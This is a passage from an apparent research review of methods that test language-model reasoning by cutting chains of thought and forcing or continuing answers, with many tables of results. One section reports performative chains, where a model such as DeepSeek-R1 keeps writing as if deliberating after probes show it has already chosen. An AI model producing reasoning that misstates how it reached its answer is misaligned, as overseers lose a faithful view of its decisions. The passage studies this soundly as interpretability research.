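A longer prefix adds relevant reasoning, but it also adds length, text in the style of reasoning, and words connected with the question. To separate these influences, Ballon and colleagues replaced each prefix with three substitutes of the same length:

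- Random tokens have the length of the prefix and nothing else. If they raised accuracy, the gain could come from the longer context alone.
- A swapped chain is the beginning of a chain for a different question. It shows whether any well-formed reasoning helps, whatever its subject.
- A shuffled chain has the original tokens in random order. It shows how much the words contribute without the argument.

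The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro. The last four columns show how many percentage points each full-length text moved accuracy from the baseline.

| Model | Accuracy with no chain | Own chain | Random tokens | Swapped chain | Shuffled chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.4% | +29.2 | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | +18.1 | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4% | +26.2 | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |
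| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | +32.1 | −1.0 | −18.4 | +10.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.4% | +33.1 | −1.6 | −13.3 | +10.8 |

Random tokens made almost no difference, so length does not explain the gain. Lanham and colleagues had also found that replacing the chain with rows of dots did not raise their older model's accuracy.

Swapping in a chain from another question lowered scores considerably on MMLU-Pro. The models seem to have used the unrelated text, and may have taken values or option letters from it. The effect was smaller on GPQA Diamond, where scores changed by between −5.7 and +3.0 points.

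Shuffled chains kept part of the gain, perhaps because jumbled text still shows which options and values came up most often. On GPQA Diamond, shuffled chains raised Qwen3-4B's score by 9.3 points, compared with 23.6 for its own chain in the original order. For gpt-oss-120b, the shuffled chain added only 0.3 points, compared with 30.8 for the original.

The controls show that the gain comes from reasoning about the particular question, in its proper order. They don't show whether the model worked out the answer or copied it from the partial chain, because a chain that merely contained the correct letter would pass all three. Random tokens would lack the letter, a swapped chain might contain a different one, and shuffling would make it hard to pick out from the other words.

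In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) wrote 96 artificial questions that held no information about their answers. Forced answers were right 25% of the time when the chain was cut before the line naming the correct letter, and 100% of the time when it was cut after that line. Forced accuracy can thus reach its maximum without the model solving anything when the partial chain already names the answer.

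### Why some curves start high

The two benchmarks gave different starting points partly because of guessing. If a model either knows the answer or picks blindly among c options, an accuracy of A means that it knows a share

(A − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c)

of the answers. On GPQA Diamond, the baselines that Ballon and colleagues measured correspond to 8% to 23% of answers known without a chain. On MMLU-Pro they correspond to 34% to 45%. The raw baselines, 30.8–42.3% and 40.4–50.4%, make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

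Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, investigated these early answers in DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b. They used GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and compared three ways to predict a model's final choice from a prefix:

- a forced answer;
- a probe, which is a small classifier that they trained to predict the final choice from the model's internal activations;
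- a reader, the separate model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text of the prefix and either named the option the chain was heading for or replied "N/A".

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the reader could. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy averaged 88% across all positions in the chain. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

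Boppana and colleagues also compared how steeply accuracy rose along the chain for the forced answers and for the reader. For DeepSeek-R1, the two slopes differed by 0.505 on MMLU-Redux but by only 0.010 on GPQA Diamond. The benchmarks were closer for gpt-oss-120b, where the slopes differed by 0.334 on MMLU-Redux and 0.185 on GPQA Diamond.

A chain is called performative when the model keeps writing as if it were still working out the answer, although a probe of its activations already indicates a confident choice. On a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from start to finish.

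Other chains did change the answer. On a question about Python, the probe favoured the option correct for Python 2 until step 38, when the model wrote about how Python 3 differs. The probe and the text then switched to the new answer together.

The gap between the reader and the other two methods depends partly on the instructions. Boppana and colleagues told the reader to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early, which keeps its early accuracy low. The difference between the two benchmarks is better evidence, because the reader had the same instructions on both.

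When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's choice as the answer, they used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On that benchmark, most of what the model wrote after that point made no difference to the result.

The shape of the curve also depends on model size. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the chain, while the probe for the full model was accurate almost from the start, so its curve was flat. The flat curves on this benchmark most likely reflect recall, since MMLU mostly tests knowledge, but the curves alone can't rule out quick computation.

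Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied models' activations just before the chain begins. They used five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none trained as reasoning models, and four tasks with yes-or-no answers. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, after "Let's think step by step:". They then averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and questions it went on to answer "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a probe.

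The probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" question above a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible | 0.808–0.961 |
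| Logical deduction about the order of objects | 0.688–0.878 |

The probe predicted both the models' mistakes and their correct answers. Qwen 2.5 3B got 21% of the anachronism questions wrong even with a chain, but the probe's AUC for predicting the model's answers was 0.996. A probe that only detected the true answer would have scored clearly lower.

Prediction was worst on logical deduction, the task where writing a chain helped most overall. Gemma 2 9B, for example, rose from 65.4% to 89.6% on that task. A forced-answer curve should therefore start high on the anachronism task and lower on logical deduction.

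Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the activations while the model was writing. This reversed the answer more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction did, which suggests that the probe's direction influences the answer. But they made the change at every token, including those of the answer, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning.

The findings carry over only partly to reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated the work on gpt-oss-20b, the AUC passed 0.9 only on the anachronisms, and changing the activations hardly ever reversed an answer. They suggest that, in such a model, most of the computation that decides the answer happens within the chain.

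The choice of problems also affects where a curve starts. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) leaves out problems that the model answers correctly without reasoning, and chains that raise its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This is sensible for finding where in a chain an answer forms, but a curve drawn from the remaining chains has to start low, so it can't show how often the model needed a chain.

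*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that, on 100 problems with a known-correct chain, forced accuracy after the early steps was about 5% of its level with the full chain and rose steadily as more steps were included. On the models' own chains, fewer than 5% of the attempts that ended correctly had the right answer after the first step. The paper concludes that the models compute their way to the answer step by step. The results count against recall of the answer and answer-first writing on these problems, but they don't rule out template matching, which can produce the same rise in accuracy.

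### Having an answer and stopping to give it

A model may be able to give the right answer long before it stops reasoning. An experimenter who cuts every chain after the same number of tokens can easily confuse when the model could answer with when it finished reasoning. After 512 tokens, one run may have finished while another is still comparing options. The finished run will probably look better, even if its reasoning up to that point was no better than the other's.

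Carlon and colleagues designed their study to separate these effects. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, and higher settings generally produce longer chains. The researchers compared each completed low- or medium-effort chain with the high-effort chain for the same question, cut to the same length. Forced answers from the completed chains were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate, which could suggest that lower effort produces better reasoning per token.

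Researchers cut every chain at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs of lower-effort and high-effort runs by which run had finished. Across eight comparisons, pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished added 3.4 to 15.8 points to lower effort's advantage. Pairs in which neither had finished added −1.0 to 3.2 points. Lower effort did better at the cutoff mainly because it had already stopped with an answer, and high effort could still end up more accurate if allowed to finish.

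An instruction can also improve the unfinished reasoning. Carlon and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritize reaching a usable answer early. On 500 MMLU-Pro questions, this raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. The share of runs that had already finished correctly rose from 18.2% to 31.9%, but the instruction also raised forced accuracy by 2.7 points among the 2,476 pairs in which both runs were unfinished. A prompt that instead announced a token limit shortened the chains by 12% to 17% but did not consistently raise accuracy at the same cut.

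Finishing its reasoning early can also make a model's wrong answers more extreme. The model gave the correct option a probability below one in ten thousand in 21% to 36% of the completed lower-effort chains, compared with at most 12% of the high-effort chains cut at the same length. Interrupted chains more often leave the correct option open, but a score based only on the top choice does not show this.

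A completion curve plotted against the number of tokens needs a second curve showing how many chains are still unfinished. By 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's chains on GPQA Diamond were unfinished. If the experimenter dropped the finished chains, each later point would cover fewer questions, the ones on which the model reasons longest. Cutting each chain at a percentage of its length keeps every question in the curve, but the experimenter can only do that after the model has written the whole chain.

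### Whether the cut distorts the answer

A critic can object that forcing an answer puts the model in a state it did not reach on its own, so the answer reflects the interruption more than the reasoning before it.

If the prefix comes from the model's own chain, everything before the cut can stay unchanged, as long as the exact tokens are restored. Converting them to text and back can divide the text differently near the cut. Carlon and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by storing the original tokens. The model still did not generate the text that closes the reasoning at that point, and if the prefix comes from a reference solution or a guide model, it did not generate the prefix either.

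Several results suggest that interrupting the chain can lower the score. In the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues found that probes predicted the final choice better than forced answers did, so the activations carried information about that choice that the forced answers did not reflect. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, the accuracy of forced answers fell in the second half of the chain. They suspect that ending the reasoning abruptly puts small models in an unfamiliar situation.

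A different model may also get more out of the same prefix. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a separate answering model called Jev read the last 1,000 tokens of each unfinished chain. When the chains were cut at 500 tokens, Jev's accuracy was 8.4 points higher than the reasoning model's when it was forced to answer. The advantage shrank to 3.2 points at 2,000 tokens. Jev has its own knowledge and abilities, so the difference doesn't measure how much information the reasoning model missed. But it shows that another model can sometimes answer correctly from a prefix after which the reasoning model's forced answer was wrong.

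According to *OS-Pruner* (2026), some models keep reasoning in the answer section when their chain is cut very early. Unless the experimenter limits the answer to a token or a short phrase, as Ballon and colleagues did, a supposedly forced answer may be a free continuation of the reasoning.

Limiting what a model can write in its answer creates a separate problem. On one polynomial problem, a small DeepSeek model used its chain only to remind itself how to multiply polynomials, and left the result for the answer section. A model that works this way can fail when forced to answer, even after its complete chain.

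Other checks support the method. Ballon and colleagues closed the Qwen3 chains in two ways, with a sentence about the user's limited time and with only the marker that ends the reasoning, and got similar curves. Carlon and colleagues compared forced answers after completed chains with the models' original answers, and the two agreed in 98.3% to 100% of cases. That check is weaker evidence about cuts in the middle of a chain, because it was done at the end, where stopping is natural. Carlon and colleagues also let the gpt-oss models write short answers instead of scoring letters, and the advantage of the completed lower-effort chains stayed almost the same, at 15.5 to 25.9 points.

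The objection is most serious for claims about what a model had concluded at a given point in its reasoning. It matters less for a completion test, which measures what the model can do with a prefix, because the interruption is part of the test conditions. If forced accuracy is well above guessing and the prefix doesn't contain the answer, the supplied steps and the model's own resources must have been enough to produce that accuracy.

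## Letting the model finish a correct partial solution

With free continuation, the model can write out the steps missing from the prefix. The strictest version of the test gives the model a correct prefix for a problem it can't normally solve. If it usually fails because it can't find or carry out a few particular steps, supplying those steps should let it finish.

### Ten models on problems they could not solve

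Li and Goyal ran this version of the test on mathematics and coding problems, and called a model's success rate its guidability. For mathematics, they used 1,507 questions from five benchmarks. They tested ten models, each of which continued reasoning from the guide's partial solution within a limit of 32,000 tokens.

They scored each model on problems that were hard for it, meaning it solved them at most once in eight unaided attempts, and on a shared set that was hard for all ten models. The table gives success rates in percent. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

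| Model | Shared, 20% prefix | Shared, 80% prefix | Shared, average | Own hard, 20% prefix | Own hard, 80% prefix | Own hard, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 1.2 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 14.6 | 43.0 | 28.4 |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 0.9 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 13.6 | 42.3 | 27.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 | 45.6 | 29.8 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 1.7 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 18.1 | 46.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.3 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 18.2 | 42.8 | 29.9 |
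| R1-Qwen-7B | 2.6 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 29.9 | 19.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 4.9 | 12.8 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 28.7 | 20.6 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 5.2 | 13.3 | 8.7 | 20.8 | 49.7 | 35.0 |
| LIMO-32B | 4.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 21.5 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 4.1 | 14.2 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 31.2 | 22.5 |

The models solved few of the shared problems, even when given most of a solution. Averaged over the ten models, success on these problems was 2.9% with a 20% prefix, 4.6% with 40%, 7.6% with 60% and 10.4% with 80%. On the models' own hard problems, the averages at the same prefix lengths were 15.0%, 22.6%, 30.4% and 38.9%. These raw scores include cases where the guide had already reached the answer within the prefix, so they overstate how often the models did the remaining work.

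When each model is tested on problems that are hard for it, small models score higher than large ones, mostly because their problems are easier. R1-Qwen-1.5B fails on many questions that R1-Qwen-32B answers easily, and a partial solution helps more on such questions. On the problems given to both models, R1-Qwen-32B averaged 9.2% and R1-Qwen-1.5B averaged 3.0%.

Li and Goyal did not measure how often the models solved the selected problems on new attempts without a prefix. This baseline matters most for the short prefixes. Suppose a model's true solve rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems. A problem it had failed eight times out of eight would have an expected solve rate of 10%, and a problem it had solved once would have one of 20%. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the selected problems would average 15% on new attempts without a prefix, the same average the models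 reached with a 20% prefix. Real solve rates tend to bunch near 0 and 1, which would lower the true baseline, but the first fifth of the guide's chain may still have added very little. This is less of a concern for the shared problems, because ten models are unlikely to have all done badly on the same problem by bad luck.

### Whether the guide's writing gets in the way

The low scores could come from the guide's unfamiliar writing rather than the difficulty of the remaining steps. To check, Li and Goyal gave each of the fifteen models prefixes for problems it had solved in all eight unaided attempts. The models correctly finished between 98.1% and 99.7% of these problems. Li and Goyal conclude that unfamiliar writing does not explain the failures on hard problems.

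The control shows that text they didn't write isn't enough on its own to make these models fail, but it doesn't show that they use that text. A model that ignored the prefix and solved the problem from scratch would score just as well, since it could already solve every problem in the set. The models can't generally be ignoring the prefix, though, because many of them went wrong when the inserted reasoning was about a different question.

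On the easy problems, the guide mostly takes steps that the model would have taken itself. On a hard problem, the guide may use a substitution or lemma that the model would not have thought of. This case is the most likely to cause trouble, because continuing from an unfamiliar idea could be harder than continuing from an unfamiliar phrasing. The 98–99% result on easy problems can't rule that out.

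Comparing the guides gives some evidence against the importance of style. Qwen3-1.7B was trained partly to imitate Qwen3-235B, so that guide's writing should be the most familiar to it. Yet it averaged 25.6% on 175 problems with Qwen3-235B, 31.1% on 245 with QwQ-32B and 33.4% on 130 with DeepSeek-R1. The comparison is rough because each guide covered a different selection of problems.

Further training can raise the scores. Li and Goyal took two small Qwen2.5 models that had stopped improving when trained to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a reward, in this case for a correct answer. Guidability rose by 8.3 and 8.7 points, and ordinary accuracy by 5.4 to 7.6 points. Because these gains are similar, the models may have become better at mathematics generally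 rather than at using other models' reasoning.

### Coding, with and without further reasoning

Prefixes helped more in coding. Seven models averaged between 36.2% and 56.4% on their own hard problems, and between 20.9% and 47.3% on shared ones. Li and Goyal also measured forced answers from the same prefixes on the models' own hard problems. The table shows the average across the seven models at each prefix length, and its last column shows the smallest and largest difference that further reasoning made for any one model.

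| Share of the guide's chain | Free continuation | Forced answer | Difference for single models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.5% | 16.0% | +0.9 to +19.0 |
| 40% | 39.6% | 29.7% | +1.1 to +20.2 |
| 60% | 54.2% | 48.2% | +0.1 to +14.3 |
| 80% | 69.5% | 68.7% | −5.2 to +5.4 |

Both curves rise steeply, but with 80% of the chain supplied, the models did almost as well when forced to answer without reasoning further as when they could continue freely. This makes it doubtful that they were building on the guide's work when the prefix was long, although free continuation alone would suggest that they were.

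Li and Goyal go further, writing that with longer prefixes, forced answers match or beat free continuation for most models. But at an 80% prefix this was true of three of the seven models, while the other four still gained 1.1 to 5.4 points from continuing to reason. The three are all 1.5-billion-parameter models, R1-Qwen-1.5B and two that other developers trained from it, and they gained at most 3.3 points at any prefix length. The other four gained 11.4 to 20.2 points at a 40% prefix, so they do seem to carry on the work when enough of it is left.

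Forcing the model to answer also restricts it less in coding than in mathematics, because the answer on most of these coding benchmarks is a program. A program takes many tokens to write, and the model can do some of the remaining work as it writes.

### Starting a solution and carrying it out

A model may fail because it never begins a workable solution, or because it begins one and then makes a mistake. Its success rate without a prefix doesn't distinguish these failures. Zhou and Li (2026) separated them in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* with Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, the player can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5.

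A program can list every solution to such a puzzle, so the researchers knew every opening that works. They grouped the solutions into families by their first number and operator. Both solutions above belong to the family "4 ×". Their 150 test problems had 379 families in all. For a problem x and a family b, the chance of solving the problem through that family is

P(solve through b | x) = P(start with b | x) × P(finish | x, started with b)

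Suppose a model opens with "4 ×" on 2% of its attempts and finishes correctly in 60% of those. It solves the puzzle this way on only 1.2% of attempts, so an observer might conclude that it can't solve it that way. Supplying the opening could raise the rate to 60%, because the model would no longer have to produce the opening itself.

Zhou and Li applied this idea to two 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models at different stages of reinforcement learning on Countdown. One run used the algorithm PPO and the other GRPO. Training made both models more accurate but narrowed the range of solutions they found. Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all possible solutions found in 320 attempts per problem fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

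The researchers then chose one or two workable families per problem and wrote the opening into the context, as in "Let me try: 4 *". They measured how often the model finished within the named family and how often it found any valid solution. The table gives these rates for the last checkpoint of each run.

| Run | Supplied text | Solved within the named family | Solved in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
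| PPO | no opening | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| PPO | first number and operator | 0.212 | 0.261 |
| PPO | completed first calculation | 0.276 | 0.329 |
| GRPO | no opening | 0.104 | 0.434 |
| GRPO | first number and operator | 0.188 | 0.354 |
| GRPO | completed first calculation | 0.225 | 0.335 |

In the PPO run, naming the opening raised success within the family almost twelvefold. Encouragement alone did not have this effect. When the supplied text followed a failed attempt, the success rate was 1.5% with either a generic cue to retry or the first number without an operator, 2.3% with a generic plan, and 21.1% with a completed first calculation.

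Part of the success is luck, because few ways of finishing remain once the opening is fixed. A model that chose among the possible continuations at random would reach the target about 7.0% of the time, compared with the 21.2% observed. On the 82 puzzles with four numbers, which leave more to do, the PPO model finished 4.9%, compared with 1.3% for random completion.

The PPO baseline also looks too low. Without an opening, the model found any valid solution on 6.0% of attempts in this set-up, compared with 28.5% in ordinary sampling on the same 150 problems. The text placed before the opening may have lowered its accuracy, and some of the rise from 0.018 to 0.212 may be a recovery from that drop. The GRPO model's baseline of 0.434 is close to its ordinary accuracy of 0.429, so its smaller rise, from 0.104 to 0.188, is more trustworthy.

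### How a correct opening can lower success

In the GRPO run, supplying a correct opening reduced the model's overall success from 43.4% to 35.4%. The simple product formula for a single chain can't produce this result. But Countdown has several routes to the target, and unaided success is an average over them:

P(solve | x) = Σ_b P(start with b | x) × P(finish | x, started with b)

where the sum also covers openings that lead nowhere, whose finishing rate is zero. Suppose a model takes its favourite opening on 90% of attempts and finishes 45% of those, and takes a rarer one on the other 10% and finishes 20%. Unaided, it solves 42.5%. With the rarer opening imposed, it solves 20%. A model that computes every step can therefore do worse with a correct prefix, if the prefix moves it off the route it handles best. Formatting may explain part of the drop in the GRPO run, since the share of replies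 in the required format fell from 94.1% to 79.3%.

Zhou and Li also distinguish the finishing rate after an imposed opening from the rate after an opening the model chose. In practice these openings appear in different contexts, though the same opening in exactly the same context would give the same result whoever wrote it. A model that arrives at "4 ×" on its own may already have tried other openings or worked out what comes next, while an imposed opening comes without that preparation. When they cut the PPO model's own successful attempts just after the answer's first operator, the model completed them correctly 99.9% of the time, but those prefixes already contained the plan for the rest.

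The same caution applies when the partial solution comes from a guide model or a reference solution. A model that rarely completes a solution it was given might still succeed from the same point if it had got there itself. Nor does a high completion rate on its own partial solutions show that it could continue one written by another source.

### How far the split reaches

Between steps 50 and 275, training narrowed the PPO model's choice of openings but made it better at finishing solutions. On the same problems and openings, its finishing rate rose by 10.7 percentage points. Zhou and Li also tracked 28 families that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the opening, the model finished 52.9% of attempts at step 275, compared with 47.5% at step 50. For these families, a zero success rate without a prefix is therefore almost no evidence of whether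 the model can do the arithmetic.

The model did much worse with other unused families. In a separate pool, the researchers supplied openings for 276 families that the model never entered, whether or not it had used them earlier in training. It finished only 8.7% of attempts. So an opening helps most when it leads into a kind of solution the model used to produce.

Longer problems leave more room for mistakes after the opening. The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH500, a selection from MATH, to test a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after reinforcement learning. They supplied first calculations that the model had made before this training but never made in 64 attempts afterward. The trained model reached the right answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500. It may sometimes have returned to its usual method, so these figures are weaker evidence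 that it followed the supplied opening than the Countdown results are.

A further experiment on 534 four-number puzzles supplied states at four depths. The trained model's advantage over the earlier checkpoint shrank as more of the calculation remained. On long problems, models struggle both to find the opening and to carry out the rest. This fits Li and Goyal's results, where models rarely solved the problem after a 20% prefix, even though that much of a reasoning chain may well reveal the method.

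### Partial solutions in training

Measuring how a model's success rate changes with the fraction of the solution it is given can help developers train it. Reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reward, and on a hard problem a model may produce none in hundreds of tries. Starting the model partway through a correct solution makes success more likely.

In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model practise finishing a correct demonstration from a point near its end, then moved the starting point back. The model was generally more accurate when it was given more of the demonstration. On GSM8K, accuracy dropped sharply each time training switched to an earlier starting point, so practice on the last steps did not fully prepare the model to complete more of the solution itself. Progress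 was steadier when they mixed all the starting points.

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, adjusted the share of the solution they revealed for each problem separately. If the model's average reward on a problem falls below a threshold, their method reveals more next time. Otherwise it reveals less. The revealed share therefore falls as the model learns, so a plot of success against share during training combines results from different versions of the model and is not the completion curve of any one of them.

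They also built an artificial task that shows how misleading a rising curve can be. The model receives a string of bits x₁, …, x_L, each 0 or 1, and must write pairs of bits yᵢ, zᵢ. It may choose each yᵢ freely, but zᵢ must satisfy

zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ ⊕ yᵢ ⊕ xᵢ, with z₀ = 0

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. For instance, if zᵢ₋₁ = 1, yᵢ = 0 and xᵢ = 1, then zᵢ must be 0. A model that knows the format but not the rule has to guess each zᵢ and is right half the time. With 16 pairs to write, it succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. With 15 pairs supplied, it succeeds once in two.

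This guessing model computes nothing, but its completion curve follows the product formula exactly, with every step rate at 0.5. The curve climbs from almost zero to 50% only because fewer guesses remain. An experimenter can detect such guessing by comparing each step's success rate with chance, as Zhou and Li did when they calculated how often random continuations reach the target.

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied problems that their starting model for training, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, almost never solved in 512 attempts. They sampled until the model produced one correct solution, then used the opening of that solution as a prefix. They plotted accuracy against prefix length for five problems. Accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key step, in one case the introduction of a lemma, and then jumped sharply.

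The model wrote these prefixes itself, so an unfamiliar style can't explain why the curve stays flat until the decisive idea appears. The rise itself is less informative, since success tends to rise along any chain selected for its correct ending, as Bachmann and colleagues proved. The position of the jump is more useful because it shows which stretch of the solution the model was unlikely to produce. Setlur and colleagues say such points typically reveal a high-level strategy, which agrees with the Countdown finding that a short opening can enable the model to finish the rest.

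### Restarting from the model's own chain

A model can also be asked to continue its own partial solution to a problem that it solves only some of the time. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) had five reasoning models answer questions from one science and three mathematics benchmarks. They cut each chain of thought after 75% of its tokens, let the model continue once from there, and checked whether it reached the same answer. They averaged the results over problems on which the model had given at least one correct and one wrong answer.

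In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the models repeated correct answers more often than wrong ones. The rates ranged from 45.0% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 14.0% to 61.7% for wrong ones. The gap was widest for Nemotron3-30B on the competition set Brumo 2025 (75.6% against 15.3%) and narrowest for Nemotron2-9B on FrontierScience-Olympiad (45.0% against 37.5%).

At the lower end of the first range, Nemotron2-9B was given the first three quarters of its own reasoning from a chain that had led to the right answer, and more than half of its continuations failed to reach that answer. A model's failure to finish from a guide's prefix is therefore weak evidence that it has trouble continuing reasoning it didn't write, unless the experimenter also knows how often it finishes correctly from its own prefixes.

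A higher repeat rate for correct answers does not by itself show that correct reasoning is more stable, because a problem usually has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. Suppose a model ignores its prefix, starts again and is right half the time, with its wrong answers spread evenly over five values. It would repeat a correct answer 50% of the time and any given wrong answer 10%. The repeat rate for correct answers has to exceed the model's ordinary accuracy on the same problems to show that the prefix matters. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, gpt-oss-120b repeated its correct answers 66.0% of the time, while its accuracy on the benchmark was about 34%. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of problems, but the large gap suggests that the model was using what it had written.

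Iwase and colleagues use the difference to choose between answers. Each answer counts for more in a vote if it comes back after the restart. With only two possible answers, pairs in which the original and the restart disagree cancel out. If π is the model's accuracy and r_C and r_W are the repeat rates for correct and wrong answers, the correct answer wins a large vote when

π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W

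For gpt-oss-120b, correct answers recur 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%, so the method selects the correct answer whenever π is above about 25%, whereas a majority vote needs π above 50%. The method only requires correct answers to recur more often than wrong ones, so its success doesn't show whether the model follows the prefix or solves the problem again.

### What a rise, a plateau and a late jump can mean

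An average curve can rise smoothly even if no single problem's curve does. On the problems that were hard for each model, Li and Goyal's models gained 7.6, 7.8 and 8.5 points with each further fifth of the guide's chain, which is nearly a straight line. The same line would appear if every problem switched from unsolved to solved at a single point and these points were spread evenly along the chains. Each of the five problems that Setlur and colleagues plotted switched in roughly this way. To tell gradual progress from many sudden jumps, an experimenter has to plot problems separately, with enough samples at each cut.

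A plateau means that the added text did not change the model's chances, and the reason depends on how high the plateau is. Near the top, the model can already take the supplied steps itself, so supplying them helps little. Near the bottom, the prefix may still lack the decisive step, or the model may be unable to use it. In the middle, the guide may be checking its work or following a dead end. A model that ignores the prefix and solves each problem from scratch also produces a flat curve, at its zero-prefix baseline.

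A jump in success late in the chain may occur where the key idea appears or where the answer is stated. Comparing free continuation with forced answers helps separate these cases. If success with free continuation jumps well before success with forced answers, the prefix has made the problem solvable, but the model still has to work out the rest. If both jump together, the prefix may already contain the answer, or the remaining work may be short enough to do without writing it down. In the coding experiment, average success under the two methods differed by 9.9 points at a 40% prefix and by less than one point at 80%, so the models' own reasoning contributed most when the guide had stopped early.

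## When the prefix gives away the answer

If the correct answer appears in the prefix, the model can succeed by copying it. The completion curve then shows how soon the chain's writer reached the answer, and the tested model's ability hardly matters. The risk is greatest with long chains, because a guide model may find its answer early and spend the rest of the chain checking it. In Li and Goyal's mathematics test, an average of 18.6% of the guides' prefixes already contained the correct answer.

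### Degrees of leakage

Leakage comes in degrees, which the pen problem can illustrate. Its answer is 36 dollars.

- The prefix states the answer. With all four steps supplied, it ends in "9 × 4 = 36".
- One trivial step remains. With three steps supplied, the model only has to multiply 9 by 4.
- The prefix fills in part of a structured answer. If the question asked for the pens kept, the pens sold and the money received, the third step would supply everything but the money.
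- The prefix narrows the options. If the question offered 18, 36, 54 and 72 dollars, a remark that Maya cannot sell all 18 pens would rule out 72. A blind guess would then be right one time in three instead of one in four.

Most detectors check only for a stated answer. Whether milder giveaways matter depends on the model and the claim the test is meant to support. A prefix that leaves only 9 times 4 to compute doesn't test a current reasoning model, but it could be a fair test of a very small one.

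### How detection goes wrong

The simplest detector searches the prefix for the correct answer. It raises a false alarm when the same number appears for another reason. If Maya sold her pens for 2 dollars each, the answer would be 18, and the search would flag "24 − 6 = 18 pens remain", two steps before the chain calculates her earnings. The correct number may also appear in a chain as one of several guesses, or as a guess that is later rejected.

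The search can also miss an answer written in another form, such as "thirty-six" or "6²" for 36. Competition problems often ask for m + n, where m/n is a fraction in lowest terms. If the prefix gives the fraction as 25/11, the model only has to add 25 and 11, but the number 36 doesn't appear in the prefix.

For AIME problems, Cheng and colleagues searched for the correct integer as a standalone number. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, and a long chain contains many small numbers, so chance matches are most likely when the answer is small.

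Cheng and colleagues used a separate DeepSeek model as a judge for answers that a text search can't identify reliably. They instructed it to find the first segment in which the chain gave the complete answer in one continuous statement, and not to solve the problem or combine partial results. They checked 50 of its verdicts by hand on each of two benchmarks and agreed with all of them, though this is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

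The check also can't reveal a weakness in the rule itself, which counts the solution as leaked only once the guide writes it out in one place. A guide that fills in a logic puzzle one square at a time has already given away the whole solution when it fills in the last square.

### Three guides and four receivers

Cheng and colleagues used these detectors to test whether models succeed before or after the answer appears. Three guide models each wrote one chain per problem. Four weaker models, the receivers, then worked from ten successively longer prefixes of each chain, both with forced answers and with free continuation. The table shows how well each model did with its own full chain.

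| Model | Role | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | guide | 84.4% | 81.2% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | guide | 70.0% | 75.6% | 90.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | guide | 76.7% | 83.2% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | receiver | 45.6% | 63.2% | 61.9% |
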